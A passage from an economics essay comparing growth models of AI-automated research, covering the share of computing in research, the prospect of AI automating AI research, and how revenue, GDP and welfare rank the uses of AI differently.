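They then simulated the future with a model in which better ideas lead to more automation, which raises output and pays for more research. If machines keep improving as they have in business as a whole, annual growth rises only from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than with constant growth. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks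 always require people.

Those two outcomes differ so much because growth leads to much more further growth in one than in the other. In the version of the model where human tasks dwindle but never disappear, a 1 percent increase in total output pays for research that eventually raises output per person further. If machines improve at the general historical rate, that further increase is 0.95 percent, so each round of growth is slightly smaller than the one before. If they improve at the computer industry's rate, it is about 2 percent, and each round is larger. Even then, the explosion takes four decades because people still perform some of the tasks that everything else depends on.

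Jones and Tonetti's model can't be used to rank research against ordinary work. They assume that research uses the same mix of inputs as the rest of the economy, so machines take over both at the same speed.

### Research that uses more computers

If AI lets laboratories replace some of their staff's work with computing, research could grow faster than the population. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied this possibility using 136 deep learning experiments in computer vision. The experiments involved two tasks, identifying what is in an image and locating objects within it. For each task, they estimated how much the result depended on computing and how much on the research team's skill, which they inferred from its publication records.

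In the combined data, 1 percent more computing was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster progress, and 1 percent more human skill with 0.28 to 0.30 percent faster progress. A laboratory that spent its money efficiently would put at least a third of it into computing. In American science and engineering, capital equipment usually accounts for 3 to 20 percent of research spending.

A larger role for capital raises long-run growth because spending on computers can grow with the whole economy, not just with the population. In their model, in the notation used earlier,

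long-run growth of A = population growth × (k + h) / (β − k)

where k is the exponent on capital in research and h is the exponent on researchers. Besiroglu and colleagues set β at 0.5 and h at 0.4. With population growth of 1 percent, raising k from 0.09 to 0.21 raises the growth of A from 1.2 to 2.1 percent a year. Their preferred estimates give growth of 2.1 to 2.4 percent, or 1.7 to 2 times the American average since 1948.

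A β of 0.5 is far below Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy. If β were 3 and everything else stayed the same, growth would rise by only 30 to 40 percent instead of nearly doubling, because most of the extra research would just offset the greater difficulty of finding ideas.

The result also requires an elasticity of substitution of one between computers and researchers. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates for computer vision cluster tightly around one. The elasticity may differ in biology, where more computing doesn't make cells grow faster. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that deep learning works similarly in many fields, but their argument covers only the programs, not the experiments that produce the data.

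### AI research as a special case

Erdil and Barnett treat AI research separately because better AI could do more AI research. If a company can run twice as many AI researchers each time its software becomes twice as efficient, progress might speed up without new computers. If research needed only thinking, they would put the odds of this at about 50%. But AI research also needs experiments, which require computing power. For comparison, they cite an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, and with thinking and computing power weighted equally at the start, unlimited thinking would raise research output only about fivefold.

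They add that researchers have automated much of their programming and laboratory work without science speeding up dramatically. This is weaker evidence about AI that replaces researchers entirely, because earlier tools still left people in charge, and people need decades of education and can concentrate for only a few hours a day.

Critics gave several reasons to expect AI research to be among the first jobs that AI takes over. AI researchers are very expensive, so replacing them saves a lot of money even if the first AI workers are expensive to run. Their employers know the work well and have detailed records of it to train AI on. Regulations rarely require a human to do the work. Research also tolerates mistakes better than a job like surgery does, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. This last reason is weaker if ruling out each bad idea takes a costly experiment.

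Several fields can also speed one another up. Suppose AI does all the research on software, and a 10 percent gain in efficiency lets a company run 10 percent more AI researchers. If β is 1.5, the added researchers eventually improve the software by a further 6 or 7 percent. That gain leads to another of about 4 percent, and the gains keep shrinking. Now suppose the AI researchers also work on chips, where β is also 1.5. Adding 10 percent more researchers then improves both software and chips by 6 or 7 percent, which together allows about 13 percent more researchers. Since that is more than the original 10 percent, progress accelerates, even though it would not in either field alone.

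In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) analyze such links between fields in general. In their model, discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. Slow steps don't prevent explosive growth if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

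The table compares the models and the assumptions that do most to produce their results.

| Model | What changes | Result | Key assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | All research becomes as computer-intensive as computer vision | TFP growth 1.7 to 2 times as high | Computers replace researchers fairly easily; ideas get harder to find slowly |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | Machines gradually take over ordinary work and research | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 | Tasks are poor substitutes for one another; machines improve as in the past |
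| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry's pace | The same, but faster | Infinite income around 2060 | All machines improve as fast as computers; no essential task always needs people |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI does all software research and 5% of other work | Infinite growth within six years | Fields strengthen one another; automation outpaces the slow steps |

No economy can have infinite income, so the explosive results mean only that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. The disagreement is mostly about how quickly machines will take over the tasks that limit progress on everything else, and data from before 2026 provide little evidence about that.

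The research organization Forethought judges the chance that AI progress could keep accelerating to be roughly 50 percent through better software alone, 65 percent through better chip designs and 80 percent through making more chips. Making more chips, the route it considers most likely to work, requires factories, power stations and construction, which is close to the broad automation that Erdil and Barnett have in mind.

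Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, still doubts that software alone will be enough. In a November 2026 discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI research would speed itself up enormously within three years on a roughly fixed supply of computers (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for AI automating all work was 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of the software acceleration above 50 percent and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would be doing all AI research by the end of 2027. If Kokotajlo is right, AI research is the most valuable early use of AI by a wide margin, for good or ill, because it determines how soon AI can do everything else.

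### Revenue, GDP and welfare

The most profitable use of AI may differ from the one that adds most to GDP, and both may differ from the one that benefits people most. Suppose an AI bookkeeper saves businesses $30 billion a year and its maker charges them $15 billion. Another AI system discovers a treatment that each year gives a million patients one extra year of healthy life, and the manufacturer charges $10,000 per patient, or $10 billion a year. If patients value a healthy year at $100,000, the treatment is worth $100 billion a year to them.

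The treatment does more than three times as much good as the bookkeeper, but the bookkeeper brings in more revenue. The bookkeeper probably adds more to GDP too, because the people who used to keep the accounts can produce something else, while the treatment is counted in GDP mainly at the price patients pay.

Erdil and Barnett's argument is strongest when applied to revenue. A company that sells AI researchers can charge no more than its customers expect to earn from the discoveries, and much of the value of a discovery goes to others. Epoch AI therefore advises AI companies that systems for ordinary office work will be more profitable than a "Nobel Laureate"-level AI scientist. This is sensible business advice, but the value that customers can't capture still benefits other people.

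Whether research is the use of AI that raises GDP the most depends mainly on the supply of AI workers and on whether they can do physical work. Erdil and Barnett are probably right that if AI could do every job, most of the extra output would come from outside research.

Critics objected that the AI leaders were talking about cured diseases and clean energy, which GDP measures badly. Erdil and Barnett accept that new technology is essential, but they claim that formal research is only a small part of what produces it, including in medicine. A vaccine also has to be manufactured and delivered before it helps anyone. Even after AI takes over research, Erdil and Barnett expect it to speed up science mainly by doing other work, such as building the facilities that experiments need.

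This is a fair point about how to divide the credit, but it doesn't show that the next AI worker would be less valuable in research. The better use differs from one disease to another. If nobody has found a treatment, more factories can't supply one, but if a good treatment exists and patients can't get it, more research on the same disease may add very little.

Broad automation also affects welfare in ways that GDP doesn't measure. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall when machines do nearly all work, because output grows enormously but workers receive a much smaller share of it. If wages fell, people who live on their pay could be worse off in a far richer economy unless they owned some of the machines or governments redistributed the income. By contrast, a new medical treatment can reach people who own nothing once its patent has expired, provided that someone pays for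 it.

Governments may rank the uses of AI in yet another order. A country could gain more power over its rivals by automating research on chips, cyberattacks and weapons than by automating shops and offices, even if the latter would benefit its citizens more.

AI companies will decide most of how AI is divided between research and other uses by selling to whoever pays the most. They will probably assign too few AI workers to discoveries that would help many people but earn little, such as new uses for off-patent drugs, unless a government or charity pays for the computing.
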